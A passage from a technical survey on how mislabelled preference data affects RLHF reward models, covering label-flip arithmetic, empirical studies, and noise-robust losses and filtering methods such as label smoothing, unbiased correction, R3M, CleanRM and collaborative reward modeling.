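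Wang and colleagues instead estimated the noise by training ten reward models on HH-RLHF. For about 25% of the training pairs, the models on average scored the response labelled worse above the other. On separate validation pairs, GPT-4 agreed with the original label for 95.6% of the 500 pairs with the highest average reward gap, but for only 16.4% of the 500 with the lowest. Many of those low-gap labels are probably mistakes, but some may be valid minority views that neither GPT-4 nor the reward models reproduce. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) gives estimates for public datasets that range from minor noise to nearly 50%.

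### Why random flips shrink gaps but keep the order

Suppose a share $p$ of the clean labels on some type of pair favours response A, and a random process flips each label with probability $e$. The share that favours A becomes

$$p'=(1-e)p+e(1-p)=\tfrac12+(1-2e)\left(p-\tfrac12\right)$$

If a fraction $e$ of labels flip at random, the distance between A's share of the labels and an even split is multiplied by $1-2e$. Most labels still favour the same response as long as fewer than half flip. For example, if 90% of clean labels favour A and 20% flip, 74% still favour A. The Bradley–Terry loss fits the reward model to label frequencies, so the ideal reward gap is $\log(p'/(1-p'))$, where $p'$ is the share of labels favouring A. In this example the gap falls from 2.20 to 1.05, and A still ranks first.

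| Clean labels favouring A | After 20% random flips | Ideal gap before | Ideal gap after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 56% | 0.41 | 0.24 |
| 75% | 65% | 1.10 | 0.62 |
| 90% | 74% | 2.20 | 1.05 |
| 99% | 79% | 4.60 | 1.35 |

Flips compress large gaps more than small ones. With 20% of labels flipped, no ideal gap can exceed 1.39, even if everyone prefers A. With the KL coefficient $\beta$ at 0.5, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of A over B by 81 when the gap is 2.20, but only by about 8 when flips reduce it to 1.05. Lowering $\beta$ would strengthen the policy's preference for A again, but no single value can correct every gap, because flips compress them unevenly.

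A reward model also can't fit all the compressed gaps at once. Suppose A leads B by 2.20 and B leads C by 2.20, so A leads C by about 4.39. If 20% of the labels are flipped, they imply gaps of 1.05, 1.05 and 1.34, and the first two no longer add up to the third. A model trained equally on all three pairs learns gaps of about 0.82, 0.82 and 1.64, which rank A, B and C correctly but don't match the label frequencies for any pair.

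Noise also varies between prompts. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* argues that people disagree more on complex or ambiguous prompts. If 90% of people prefer A on two prompts, but 5% of labels flip on the first and 35% on the second, the reward gaps that best fit the labels are 1.82 and 0.49. Both rankings are right, but the policy gets a much stronger signal from the first prompt.

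### Too few labels and too much memory

These ideal gaps assume many labels on each type of pair. With three labels, the majority is wrong 2.8% of the time if each label has a 90% chance of favouring A, and 16.8% of the time if the chance is 74%. Measuring A's lead over an even split with the same relative precision takes about six times as many labels at 74% as at 90%.

Aouad and colleagues tested whether their rule for how quality grows with the number of comparisons still holds when labels are noisy. They drew labels at random from the Bradley–Terry probabilities instead of always favouring the response with the higher gold score, which changed 33.6% of 300,000 labels. The rule still fitted, but slightly less well, explaining about 95% to 96% of the variation. They suspect the noise needs more comparisons to average out.

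A large network can also memorise individual pairs. If it memorises a mislabelled pair, correct labels on similar pairs no longer offset the error, and the loss on that pair keeps falling as the reward gap grows in the wrong direction. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* reports that reward models tend to memorise such errors. But memorisation is not inevitable, since the ten models that Wang and colleagues trained still ranked about a quarter of their training pairs opposite to the labels.

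### Four datasets with 30% of labels flipped

Shen and colleagues provided early evidence that reward models tolerate random label flips. They trained models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters on four public datasets with 30% of the labels flipped. The table shows how much of each model's highest accuracy remained.

| Base model | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | LMSYS | SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
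| OPT, 350 million | 88.6% | 95.0% | 94.9% | 92.6% |
| TinyLlama, 1 billion | 90.1% | 95.4% | 95.4% | 94.4% |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 78.9% | 93.3% | 94.6% | 84.9% |
| Llama 2 Chat, 7 billion | 92.7% | 93.6% | 92.4% | 90.7% |

They conclude that performance holds up until 30% to 40% of labels are flipped. But reporting the share of original accuracy that a model keeps makes the losses look small, because guessing already gives 50% accuracy. A model that started at 70% and kept 93% of that would fall to 65% and lose a quarter of its advantage over guessing. If it kept 78.9%, as Llama 2 did on HH-RLHF, it would fall to 55% and lose about three quarters of that advantage.

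The models' probabilities moved towards 0.5 as the noise increased, as the calculation above predicts. On UltraFeedback, the expected calibration error fell from 0.183 to 0.086, so a lower calibration error isn't evidence of better labels. The drop suggests that the original model was overconfident and that the flips partly corrected this.

### Choice blindness and the shrinking reward gap

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) studied both the people who give labels and the models that learn from them. Fifty online participants each compared 20 pairs of AI responses from HH-RLHF. On four of the 20 trials, the next page presented the rejected response as the participant's choice and asked for a justification. Participants failed to point out 91% of the 200 swaps, an effect psychologists call choice blindness.

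In 21% of the swaps, the justification matched the substituted response. In another 34.5% it matched the response the participant had chosen, so some people may have remembered their choice without noticing or mentioning the swap. The missed swaps suggest that many of these preferences were weak, but they don't make the labels wrong, because an ordinary labelling task would already have recorded the real choice. The participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time.

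Wu then flipped between 10% and 50% of the labels in HH-RLHF's 160,800 training pairs, trained reward models based on DeBERTa-v3-base (86 million parameters) and Gemma-2-2B (2 billion), and tested them on 8,552 unaltered pairs. DeBERTa's accuracy fell by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of the labels flipped, 2.5 with 20%, 4.5 with 30% and 17.4 with 50%, which left it close to chance.

The average reward gap fell much faster. According to curves fitted to the results, it halved at 16.3% corruption for DeBERTa and at 32.6% for Gemma. Wu suggests that larger models may be more robust, but Gemma's figure must partly reflect how it was trained, because the gaps of a model that reproduced the label frequencies exactly would halve at or below 25% corruption. The artificial flips were also added to HH-RLHF's existing errors, which Wu estimates at 10% to 15% of labels.

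The rankings changed more than the small drop in accuracy suggests. With 10% of the training labels corrupted, DeBERTa ranked 11.3% of the test pairs differently from the model trained on the original labels. Accuracy fell by only 0.9 points, so about 6.1% of pairs must have changed from right to wrong and 5.2% from wrong to right. Some of these changes might also occur between two training runs on identical labels.

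Corruption also made DeBERTa rely more on length. The correlation between response length and score rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 at 30% corruption. Random flips don't favour long answers, but a model can learn a simple feature like length from relatively few good labels, while the noise may hide subtler signs of quality.

The effect also depended on which labels were wrong. Wu flipped either the 30% of pairs with the smallest reward gaps or the 30% with the largest. Flipping the close pairs nearly destroyed both models' ability to separate good responses from bad, while flipping the clear pairs left most of it intact. This is surprising, because the Bradley–Terry gradient is largest when a label contradicts a confident prediction, and a model that reproduced the flipped labels would rank the clear pairs backwards. The result needs replication before developers use it to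 decide which labels to check.

Finally, Wu used the reward models to pick the best of up to 64 responses to each of 200 prompts, and judged the picks with the uncorrupted reward model. The benefit of picking shrank as corruption increased and disappeared at 50%. But even the models trained with 50% corruption gave their chosen responses higher scores as the number of candidates grew, so the failure could not be detected from their scores alone.

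### Random ratings and shifted ratings

*Beyond Binary Preferences* compared two kinds of noise in ratings from −3 to +3. The sign of a rating shows which response is better, and the size shows by how much. One kind of noise moved ratings up or down one level with equal odds, and the other replaced them with random ratings. The paper's reward model learns cut-off points that divide the reward gap between two responses into seven ranges, one for each rating. The table shows the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter model.

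| Ratings altered | RewardBench, shifted | RewardBench, random | RM-Bench, shifted | RM-Bench, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 84.3% | 84.3% | 65.4% | 65.4% |
| 25% | 82.8% | 80.4% | 67.3% | 65.5% |
| 50% | 82.9% | 75.7% | 66.9% | 62.9% |
| 75% | 80.8% | 72.2% | 65.5% | 59.7% |
| 100% | 84.6% | 53.2% | 64.7% | 45.2% |

Replacing every rating with a random one left the model near or below chance, while shifting every rating barely changed average accuracy. Small differences in the table may be noise, since accuracy on RewardBench's reasoning questions ranged from 72.6% to 88.1% across the four shifted runs.

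The shifts are equally likely to go up or down, so they largely average out, although the paper calls them "systematic" and attributes their small effect to the learned cut-offs absorbing them. A one-level shift also can't reverse a preference. At worst it turns a slight preference into a tie, whereas a random rating has the opposite sign three times in seven. The experiment therefore mainly compares noise that can't reverse a preference with noise that often does.

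Learned cut-offs could correct for some systematic errors. If annotators always exaggerated the strength of their preferences by one level, the cut-offs could move to compensate. But the cut-offs couldn't correct for annotators favouring longer answers, because that error depends on the responses and not on how annotators use the scale.

### Errors that favour one kind of answer

Systematic errors can reverse a ranking even when they change fewer labels than random errors do. Suppose 60% of people prefer the shorter of two answers, which gives an ideal gap of 0.41. If 25% of the labels flip at random, 55% still favour the shorter answer and the gap falls to 0.20. If annotators instead pick the longer answer 25% of the time regardless of content, only 45% of labels favour the shorter answer and the gap becomes −0.20. This habit changes only 15% of the labels, because in the rest of that 25%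 the annotators would have preferred the longer answer anyway.

If 60% of people prefer the longer of two answers, but labelers' habit of picking longer answers raises its share of the labels to 70%, the reward gap between the two answers widens from 0.41 to 0.85. The reward model learns to give extra credit for length, and more labels of the same kind only make its estimate of this bonus more precise.

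Ghafouri and colleagues found signs of systematic error in two datasets of human feedback, where annotators' inconsistencies tended to lean in one direction. Excluding the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. Some of this change may have occurred because the excluded annotators also held different views.

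Systematic errors can come from software too. Wu describes a scoring bug in UltraFeedback that went unnoticed for months until someone inspected the data by hand. Correcting the ratings changed the preferred response in nearly half the examples.

Held-out accuracy may not reveal errors that a reward model learns from biased labels, because the test labels usually come from the same process as the training labels and share their biases. Loss functions that correct for a known rate of random label flips can restore the reward gaps between responses that the flips shrink, but they don't remove these biases.

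## Loss functions that allow for wrong labels

Wrong labels distort the reward gaps because the Bradley–Terry loss treats every label as correct. Developers can instead use a loss that allows for wrong labels. Most such losses need an assumed error rate, $\varepsilon$, the probability that a label marks the wrong response as preferred.

### Label smoothing

Label smoothing counts each label mostly as given and partly in reverse. If $L(\Delta)=-\log\sigma(\Delta)$ is the Bradley–Terry loss, the smoothed loss is

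$$L_{\mathrm{smooth}}(\Delta)=(1-\varepsilon)\,L(\Delta)+\varepsilon\,L(-\Delta)$$

With $\varepsilon$ at 0.1, the model trains as if nine in ten annotators had chosen the labelled winner and one had chosen the other response. The gradient has size $\sigma(-\Delta)-\varepsilon$, so the gap $\Delta$ stops growing once the model gives the other response a probability of $\varepsilon$. Even when all the labels agree, this loss is minimized at a gap of $\log((1-\varepsilon)/\varepsilon)$, while the plain loss puts no limit on the gap. The minimizing gap is 2.20 for an assumed error rate of 0.1 and 1.39 for 0.2.

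This brings the ideal reward gaps for clear pairs closer to those for doubtful ones. With an assumed label error rate of 0.2, a pair on which 90% of labels agree has an ideal gap of 1.05, only 0.34 below that of a unanimous pair. A policy trained on these rewards is then penalised only slightly more for a response that everyone rejects than for one that a tenth of people prefer.

Smoothing has the same average effect on the loss as flipping a share $\varepsilon$ of the labels at random. If the labels already contain random mistakes, smoothing shrinks the gaps a second time. In the earlier example, mistakes in 20% of the labels had already reduced a gap of 2.20 to 1.05, and smoothing with $\varepsilon$ set to the true 20% error rate reduces it further, to 0.59.

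Smoothing limits memorisation. When a network memorises a mislabelled pair, the gradient widens the reward gap in the wrong direction only up to 1.39, and shrinks it beyond that. Smoothing also leaves the ideal ranking of each pair unchanged if $\varepsilon$ is below one half, so any effect on held-out accuracy must come from limited data or from how the network generalises.

In 2023 Mitchell applied smoothing to direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model, and called the result conservative DPO. DPO scores a response by $\beta$ times the log of the ratio of its probability under the policy to its probability under the starting model. In *Provably Robust DPO*, Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024) note that Wang and colleagues trained reward models with the same smoothed loss, and that it worked better than the plain loss on noisy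 data.

### A loss that is right on average

A developer can reverse the shrinkage by including labelling mistakes in the predicted probability. If the model predicts that people prefer a response with probability $\sigma(\Delta)$, a label should favour it with probability $(1-\varepsilon)\sigma(\Delta)+\varepsilon\,\sigma(-\Delta)$. The negative log of this probability is a loss known as forward correction. When 74% of labels favour A and the error rate $\varepsilon$ is 0.2, the best fit is $\sigma(\Delta)=0.9$, which restores the gap of 2.20.

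Chowdhury and colleagues object that the average of this loss over random flips differs from the loss on clean labels. They look for a corrected loss $\tilde L$ whose average is exactly right, whichever response people really prefer. This gives two equations:

$$(1-\varepsilon)\tilde L(\Delta)+\varepsilon\tilde L(-\Delta)=L(\Delta)$$

$$\varepsilon\tilde L(\Delta)+(1-\varepsilon)\tilde L(-\Delta)=L(-\Delta)$$

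Multiplying the first by $1-\varepsilon$ and the second by $\varepsilon$, then subtracting, leaves

$$\tilde L(\Delta)=\frac{(1-\varepsilon)L(\Delta)-\varepsilon L(-\Delta)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

Smoothing adds a share of the reversed loss, whereas this correction subtracts one. Both equal the plain loss when the error rate is zero.

If the reward model scores the better response 2 points above the other, the plain loss is 0.127 with a right label and 2.127 with a wrong one. At an error rate of 0.2, the corrected loss is −0.54 with a right label and 2.79 with a wrong one. Since 80% of labels are right, the corrected loss averages $0.8\times(-0.54)+0.2\times2.79=0.127$, the same as the plain loss with a right label.

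The correction makes the loss on any one pair more variable. The two possible values are now 3.33 apart instead of 2, and in general the gap grows by a factor of $1/(1-2\varepsilon)$. Chowdhury and colleagues' bound on the policy's error grows by the same factor, so reaching a given quality takes about $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as many comparisons as with clean labels.

| Error rate | Distance between the two losses at a gap of 2 | Growth in error | Comparisons needed, relative to clean labels |
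|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 1.25 | 1.6 |
| 0.2 | 3.3 | 1.67 | 2.8 |
| 0.3 | 5.0 | 2.5 | 6.3 |
| 0.4 | 10 | 5 | 25 |
| 0.45 | 20 | 10 | 100 |

They also note that the variance stays bounded if the developer drops the division by $1-2\varepsilon$, which doesn't change the best policy. But this shrinks the useful part of the loss by the same factor, so the signal-to-noise ratio doesn't improve. Much of the problem comes from the noise itself, because labels that are wrong nearly half the time contain little information for any method to recover.

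The guarantee applies fully only to simple policies in which the log of a response's probability is linear in fixed features. It also requires the starting policy's responses to cover those features well. Chowdhury and colleagues acknowledge that for neural networks, part of the error bound remains no matter how many comparisons there are.

They tested the losses on writing positive film reviews, with a sentiment classifier as the true reward. They kept only pairs whose true rewards differed by more than 0.1, then flipped 40% of the labels at random. The table shows the average true reward, which can be at most about 1.

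| Training loss and labels | Policy trained on a reward model | Policy trained directly with DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Plain loss, clean labels | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Plain loss, 40% flipped | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| Smoothed loss, 40% flipped | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| Corrected loss, 40% flipped | 0.94 | 0.99 |

The corrected loss did best in both settings. Smoothing helped with a separate reward model but did worse than the plain loss in DPO. In a test of general win rates with an assumed rate of 0.1, the losses ranked in the same order as in DPO on film reviews. The policy based on Llama 2 7B improved on its starting model by 51.2% with the corrected loss, 45.8% with the plain loss and 39.2% with smoothing.

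The film-review test suits the correction well, because the mistakes were random and equally likely on every pair. It also measures the policy's reward instead of the reward model's accuracy, and only the plain loss was run on clean labels. It therefore doesn't test how much accuracy a developer would lose by using smoothing or correction to allow for mistakes that weren't there.

### When the assumed error rate is wrong

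If a share $p'$ of the observed labels favours A, the corrected loss fits the model to a share of

$$\frac{p'-\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

This reverses the effect of random flips if $\varepsilon$ equals the true error rate. The table shows what happens if it doesn't, for a pair with a true error rate of 0.2 and 90% of clean labels favouring A, which makes the correct gap 2.20.

| Assumed error rate | Ideal gap with smoothing | Ideal gap with the corrected loss |
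|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| 0.1 | 0.81 | 1.39 |
| 0.2 | 0.59 | 2.20 |
| 0.25 | 0.49 | 3.89 |
| 0.3 | 0.39 | No limit |

Assuming too low an error rate leaves some of the shrinkage in place. Assuming too high a rate is more dangerous, because the corrected share soon exceeds 100% and the loss then keeps falling as the gap grows. Honest disagreement causes the same problem. If 10% of people prefer B and no labels are wrong, an assumed rate of 0.1 counts their labels as mistakes and removes the limit on the gap.

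Using the correct rate doesn't fully prevent score gaps from growing without limit either. Most preference pairs have only one label, so a network that can memorise individual pairs fits each one as if its labels were unanimous. With an assumed rate of 0.2, a unanimous pair has a corrected share of 133%, so the gradient never falls below 0.33 however wide the gap becomes. The corrected loss therefore needs something else to limit the scores. Chowdhury and colleagues assume bounded scores in their theory.

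In practice, developers choose the assumed rate of wrong labels by cross-validation, trying several values and keeping the one that works best on data left out of training. This is difficult when the validation labels contain the same mistakes. The uncorrected model reproduces the frequencies of those labels, so it scores best if developers measure the plain loss on them. Accuracy isn't much help either, because changing the assumed rate mostly changes the gaps between rewards, not the rankings.

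The Bradley–Terry formula offers one possible way to check an assumed flip rate, because it implies that the gap between A and C equals the gap between A and B plus the gap between B and C. In the earlier example with three responses, random flips left gaps of 1.05 between A and B, 1.05 between B and C, and 1.34 between A and C. Correcting for an assumed rate of 0.1 changes these to 1.39, 1.39 and 1.87, which still don't add up. Correcting for the true rate of 0.2 gives 2.20, 2.20 and 4.39, which add up apart from rounding. But real preferences follow the formula only roughly, so a mismatch could also have causes other than a wrong rate.

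Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, argue that methods based on a known flip rate make strong assumptions that may be unrealistic. Their method, a form of worst-case training, uses an estimate of how many people prefer each response. When a pair has only one yes-or-no label, the method reduces to ordinary DPO unless the developer first smooths the label, which again requires choosing an $\varepsilon$.

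### R3M and a separate correction for each pair

A single error rate treats every label as equally doubtful. Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, assume instead that most labels are reliable and a few are badly wrong. Their method, R3M, gives each pair $i$ its own correction, $\delta_i$, and learns it together with the reward model:

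$$-\log\sigma(\Delta_i+\delta_i)+\lambda|\delta_i|$$

If a label contradicts a confident prediction, a positive $\delta_i$ can account for it without a large change in the scores. The penalty $\lambda$ makes corrections costly, so pairs that fit the model well get none. For a fixed reward model, the best correction is

$$\delta_i=\max\left\{\log\left(\tfrac1\lambda-1\right)-\Delta_i,\;0\right\}$$

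The extra computation is negligible because the formula gives the correction directly. With $\lambda$ at 0.5, the logarithm is zero. A pair with a gap of −4 then gets a correction of 4, and the loss treats the two responses as if they had equal scores.

With this correction substituted in, R3M's gradient is the same as the plain loss's until it reaches $\lambda$, and then it stays at $\lambda$, which limits the effect of every label. The table compares the losses at an assumed error rate of 0.2, with $\lambda$ at 0.5 for R3M. A positive number means training moves the gap in the direction of the label.

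| Loss | Label agrees with a gap of 2 | Label contradicts a gap of 2 | Label contradicts a gap of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| Smoothed | −0.08 | 0.68 | 0.78 |
| Forward correction | 0.09 | 0.23 | 0.05 |
| Unbiased correction | 0.45 | 1.21 | 1.32 |
| R3M | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Forward correction gives almost no weight to a label that contradicts a very confident prediction. This works well when the label is wrong, but makes it hard for the model to correct its own confident mistakes. The unbiased correction gives the same label more influence than the plain loss does, and relies on the more numerous correct labels to outweigh the wrong ones. R3M gives the label an intermediate amount of influence.

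Limiting the gradient also widens gaps. With $\lambda$ at 0.5, labels that favour A 74% of the time give an ideal gap of 1.55, compared with 1.05 under the plain loss. If 90% of the labels would have favoured A without mistakes, this recovers part of the lost gap. But if 70% of people prefer A and every label reflects the labeller's real preference, the same setting widens the gap from 0.85 to 1.30, which is too wide.

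Bukharin and colleagues prove that R3M can recover the rewards about as accurately as training on clean labels, provided that the number of wrong labels grows more slowly than the dataset. A fixed error rate, such as 10% or 20%, breaks this condition. The theorem also sets the penalty at $1/n$ in an objective that averages the loss over $n$ pairs but sums the corrections. Each unit of correction then adds $1/n$ to the objective and lowers the average loss by less than $1/n$. The best correction is therefore always zero, and R3M reduces to minimizing the plain Bradley–Terry loss, so any evidence that R3M improves on the plain loss has to come from experiments.

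In the first set of experiments, Bukharin and colleagues trained simulated robots on simulated labels, using three tasks, three kinds of mistake and three levels of each kind. In the first kind, labels were random, with more mistakes on close pairs. In the second, labels gave too much weight to the end of a movement. In the third, labels were reversed on the pairs with the largest true difference. The table gives average scores over the tasks and levels, where 1 means the policy did as well as one trained on the true reward.

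| Kind of mistake | Plain loss | R3M |
|---|---|---|
| Random, mostly on close pairs | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| Too much weight on the end of a movement | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| Clearest pairs reversed | 0.46 | 0.51 |

R3M beat the plain loss in 26 of the 27 settings, although results often varied widely between runs. The exception was a running task with 6.25% of labels reversed, where R3M scored 0.90 and the plain loss 0.94. R3M assumes that the data contain a few serious mistakes, which fits the third kind of noise best, but its average gain was smallest there. The gain was largest when labels were drawn at random from the Bradley–Terry formula, with the true scores divided by 1, 2 or 3. The plain loss would rank those pairs correctly with enough data, so R3M's advantage probably comes from learning better from limited data.

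Reversing the labels on the clearest pairs did severe damage. At the highest level, with a quarter of the labels reversed, the running robot's score fell to 0.09 with the plain loss and 0.21 with R3M. Wu found the opposite in language reward models: reversing clear pairs did less harm than reversing close ones. The two studies used very different networks and measures of success, so their results don't show which mistakes developers should worry about most.

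In their language experiments, Bukharin and colleagues combined R3M with DPO, which uses no separate reward model. They trained the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on existing human labels and had Claude 3 Sonnet compare its responses with those of the starting model. On dialogue, the win rate rose from 57.2% with ordinary DPO to 63.5% with R3M, but each figure varied by more than 3 points over three runs. On summaries, it rose from 60.0% to 62.3%. A method that removed suspect pairs and trained again did slightly better than R3M on summaries (63.2%) but worse on dialogue (53.3%), and took twice as much computation. R3M also did better than DPO when the researchers flipped 10% or 20% of the labels.

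R3M gave a nonzero correction to 1.2% of the dialogue pairs and 10.8% of the summary pairs. Claude 3 agreed with the labels on those pairs less often, so the corrections help to find doubtful labels. But they aren't a good estimate of the error rate, because their number depends on the chosen $\lambda$, and Wu estimates that 10% to 15% of the labels in HH-RLHF, the dialogue dataset, are wrong. None of these robot or language tests used labels known to be correct, so they don't show whether R3M reduces accuracy on clean data.

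### CleanRM and error rates that vary between responses

Labeling mistakes are more common in ambiguous cases than in clear ones, such as a reply that sets a meeting for 2 PM when the user asked for 10 AM. *CleanRM* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) estimates a different error rate for each response, using a small set of trusted ratings.

CleanRM learns from ratings of single responses rather than from preference pairs. Each rating is 1 for good or 0 for bad, and might come from a user clicking "like". Pan and colleagues argue that products can collect such ratings more easily than comparisons, and leave the extension to pairs for future work. Let $\mu(x)$ be the probability that a response $x$ gets a 0 if it is good, and $\nu(x)$ the probability that it gets a 1 if it is bad.

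The noisy ratings alone generally can't reveal these rates, just as a 70/30 split of labels doesn't show how many are mistakes. CleanRM uses the trusted ratings to supply the missing information:

1. A small network predicts $\mu$ and $\nu$ for every response with a noisy rating.
2. The method uses these rates to convert each noisy rating $r$ into an estimate of the true one:

$$\hat r=\frac{r-\nu}{1-\mu-\nu}$$

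3. It compares the estimates with the trusted ratings by optimal transport, which finds the cheapest way to match one collection of points to another. A match costs more if the ratings differ or if the network represents the two responses differently.
4. Training adjusts the predicted rates to lower the total cost.
5. The reward model then trains on the noisy ratings with a corrected loss.

If $\ell_1$ and $\ell_0$ are the ordinary losses for ratings of 1 and 0, the corrected loss for an observed 1 is

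$$\tilde\ell_1=\frac{(1-\nu)\,\ell_1-\mu\,\ell_0}{1-\mu-\nu}$$

The loss for an observed 0 has the same form, with the two ratings swapped and the two rates swapped. If both rates equal $\varepsilon$, this is the correction Chowdhury and colleagues use.

The corrected loss is right on average if the predicted rates are right and $\mu+\nu$ is below 1 for every response. To show that the method can find the right rates, Pan and colleagues make the stronger assumption that every small neighbourhood of similar responses contains both truly good and truly bad ones. This assumption is least plausible in clear cases, since a good representation should put obviously good responses near each other.

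The proof also doesn't guarantee that the training procedure finds the right rates, because the proof uses averages over many ratings, while the printed algorithm matches individual estimates. If $\mu$ is 0.2 and $\nu$ is 0.1, the formula turns an observed 1 into 1.29 and an observed 0 into −0.14. Over many ratings, these average to exactly 1 for good responses and 0 for bad ones. But no choice of valid rates can turn an individual observed 1 into anything below 1. Pan and colleagues knew the true rates because they simulated the noise, but they evaluate the final reward predictions and don't compare the estimated rates with the true ones.

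The experiments used three public datasets, with scores converted into good or bad ratings. All but 5% of the training ratings were corrupted, with each response's error rate set from the predictions of a model trained on clean ratings. All the methods started from the same existing reward model. The table shows $R^2$ on clean test ratings, where 1 is a perfect prediction and 0 is no better than always predicting the average.

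| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | −0.187 | 0.383 | 0.652 |
| Corrected loss with one error rate for all | 0.100 | 0.423 | 0.689 |
| Separate rates with forward correction | 0.232 | 0.444 | 0.735 |
| TrainRef, the best rival | 0.291 | 0.470 | 0.771 |
| CleanRM | 0.343 | 0.483 | 0.803 |

Estimating separate rates accounts for much of the improvement over a single rate, as expected when the simulated rates vary between responses. The unbiased loss then did better than forward correction on all three datasets. CleanRM also had the lowest squared error of the 21 denoising methods, but this adds little to the $R^2$ result because $R^2$ is calculated from squared error. Several other methods had a lower average absolute error on each dataset. This is weaker evidence against CleanRM than it seems, because absolute error on yes-or-no ratings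 favors predictions near 0 or 1 even when the true probability is less extreme.

CleanRM's lead over TrainRef was smaller, at 0.010 to 0.017, in a test on PKU-SafeRLHF with four other language models of 8 to 70 billion parameters. The tables don't include variation between runs, so differences this small may be due to chance. CleanRM's gains over training without correction were much larger, from 0.106 to 0.153.

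Pan and colleagues then trained two 8-billion-parameter policies using the PKU-SafeRLHF reward models. On HarmBench, a test with harmful requests, 66.5% of the Qwen3 policy's responses were safe with the uncorrected reward model, 74.9% with TrainRef and 79.4% with CleanRM. CleanRM was also best on two other safety tests and with the second policy. But the judge counted any refusal of a harmful request as safe, and these tests didn't measure whether the policies still answered harmless requests. Pan and colleagues trained for only 20 steps to avoid over-optimisation, so the results don't show how CleanRM would perform in a longer run.

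They also varied the average error rate from 5% to 20%. On UltraFeedback, extra trusted ratings made almost no difference at 5% but clearly helped at 15%. They didn't test CleanRM on entirely clean ratings. If it predicted error rates of zero, the corrected loss would be the same as the ordinary one and accuracy wouldn't change, but the experiments don't show whether it would predict zero on clean ratings.

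## Filtering, flipping and reweighting preference data

Loss corrections keep every preference pair and change how the reward model learns from it. Developers can also change the dataset by removing a pair that looks mislabelled, flipping its label, softening the label so that it counts partly in reverse, or giving the pair less weight. These changes all depend on finding the bad labels, so researchers look for a high loss, a low average reward gap across several reward models, disagreement with a more trusted model, or a harmful influence on a validation set.

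### What a high loss says about a label

A pair has a high loss when its label contradicts the reward model's prediction. Suppose the model's reward gaps match people's real preferences, and random mistakes affect a share $\varepsilon$ of the labels. If a label contradicts a gap of size $g$, Bayes' rule gives the odds that the label is wrong:

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}\,e^{g}$$

| Gap that the label contradicts | Chance the label is wrong, 5% error rate | Chance the label is wrong, 20% error rate |
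|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 20% |
| 1 | 13% | 40% |
| 2 | 28% | 65% |
| 4 | 74% | 93% |

Flipping a label improves the data only if the label is more likely wrong than right. At an error rate of 20%, this is true of labels that contradict a reward gap of more than 1.39. At 5%, the gap must exceed 2.94, so a cutoff that works on one dataset can harm a cleaner one.

The calculation also relies on a model trained on the same labels. If the model has memorised a wrong label, the loss on that pair is low, so the mistake stays hidden. If the model misjudges some type of response, correct labels on that type have a high loss. Much of the research on filtering is about avoiding this circularity.

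### Flipping and softening with ten reward models

Wang and colleagues sorted the training pairs in HH-RLHF by preference strength, their term for the average reward gap across their ten models. They then split the pairs into ten equal groups and trained a new reward model on each. On the validation set, models trained on the two weakest groups did worse than guessing, and models trained on the next two did about as well as guessing. When the researchers flipped the labels in the two weakest groups, those groups became useful for training.

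Flipping the labels of pairs with a strength near zero would gain nothing, because GPT-4 agreed with 54.4% of them, so Wang and colleagues soften these labels instead. A model trained only on the strongest tenth of pairs reached a training loss near zero very quickly while its validation loss rose, which the researchers attribute to learning surface patterns. A filter that kept only the strongest pairs would therefore probably produce a worse reward model. Softening the labels helped with these pairs too.

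They also added a margin, which asks for a wider reward gap on pairs with a higher strength $\hat\mu$:

$$-\log\sigma(\Delta-\hat\mu)$$

The paper prints $\hat\mu$ outside the logistic function, where it could not affect training, but the paper's explanation fits the version above. Suspect pairs have negative strength, so the margin weakens their labels. If a label contradicts a gap of 4 and the strength is −4, the gradient falls from 0.98 to 0.5, the same as in R3M with a penalty of 0.5.

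GPT-4 then compared responses from policies trained on these reward models with those from a policy trained on an ordinary reward model. Some comparisons were ties.

| Change | Harmlessness, wins and losses | Helpfulness, wins and losses |
|---|---|---|
| Margin only | 22% and 6% | 21% and 21% |
| Weakest 10% flipped | 66% and 10% | 20% and 20% |
| Weakest 10% flipped, with margin | 59% and 6% | 28% and 16% |
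| Softened labels, with margin | 69% and 7% | 24% and 16% |

Flipping and softening greatly improved harmlessness but improved helpfulness much less. None of these runs used a KL penalty, so the ordinary reward model's errors had their full effect on the policy trained with it. The gains might be smaller in a more typical setup.

### Two models that filter each other's data

A model that filters pairs by its own loss keeps the ones that agree with its mistakes and then trains on them again. Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2025), in *Two Minds Better Than One*, try to break this loop by training two reward models side by side. Their method, Collaborative Reward Modeling (CRM), has three steps:

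1. Before each pass over the data, sort the pairs from the widest reward gap to the narrowest, so that training moves from easy pairs to hard ones.
2. For each batch, compute both models' Bradley–Terry losses on every pair.
3. Train each model on the pairs that had the lowest loss under the other model, and skip the rest.

CRM skipped 20% of each batch when the researchers had flipped 0% or 20% of the labels, and 30% when they had flipped 40%. With 40% flipped, about one in seven of the remaining labels would be wrong even with a perfect filter. The table shows the accuracy of 3-billion-parameter models. The first four columns of results come from models trained on HH-RLHF, and the averages cover five tests of models trained on three datasets.

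| Labels flipped | HH-RLHF, standard | HH-RLHF, CRM | RewardBench, standard | RewardBench, CRM | Average, standard | Average, CRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
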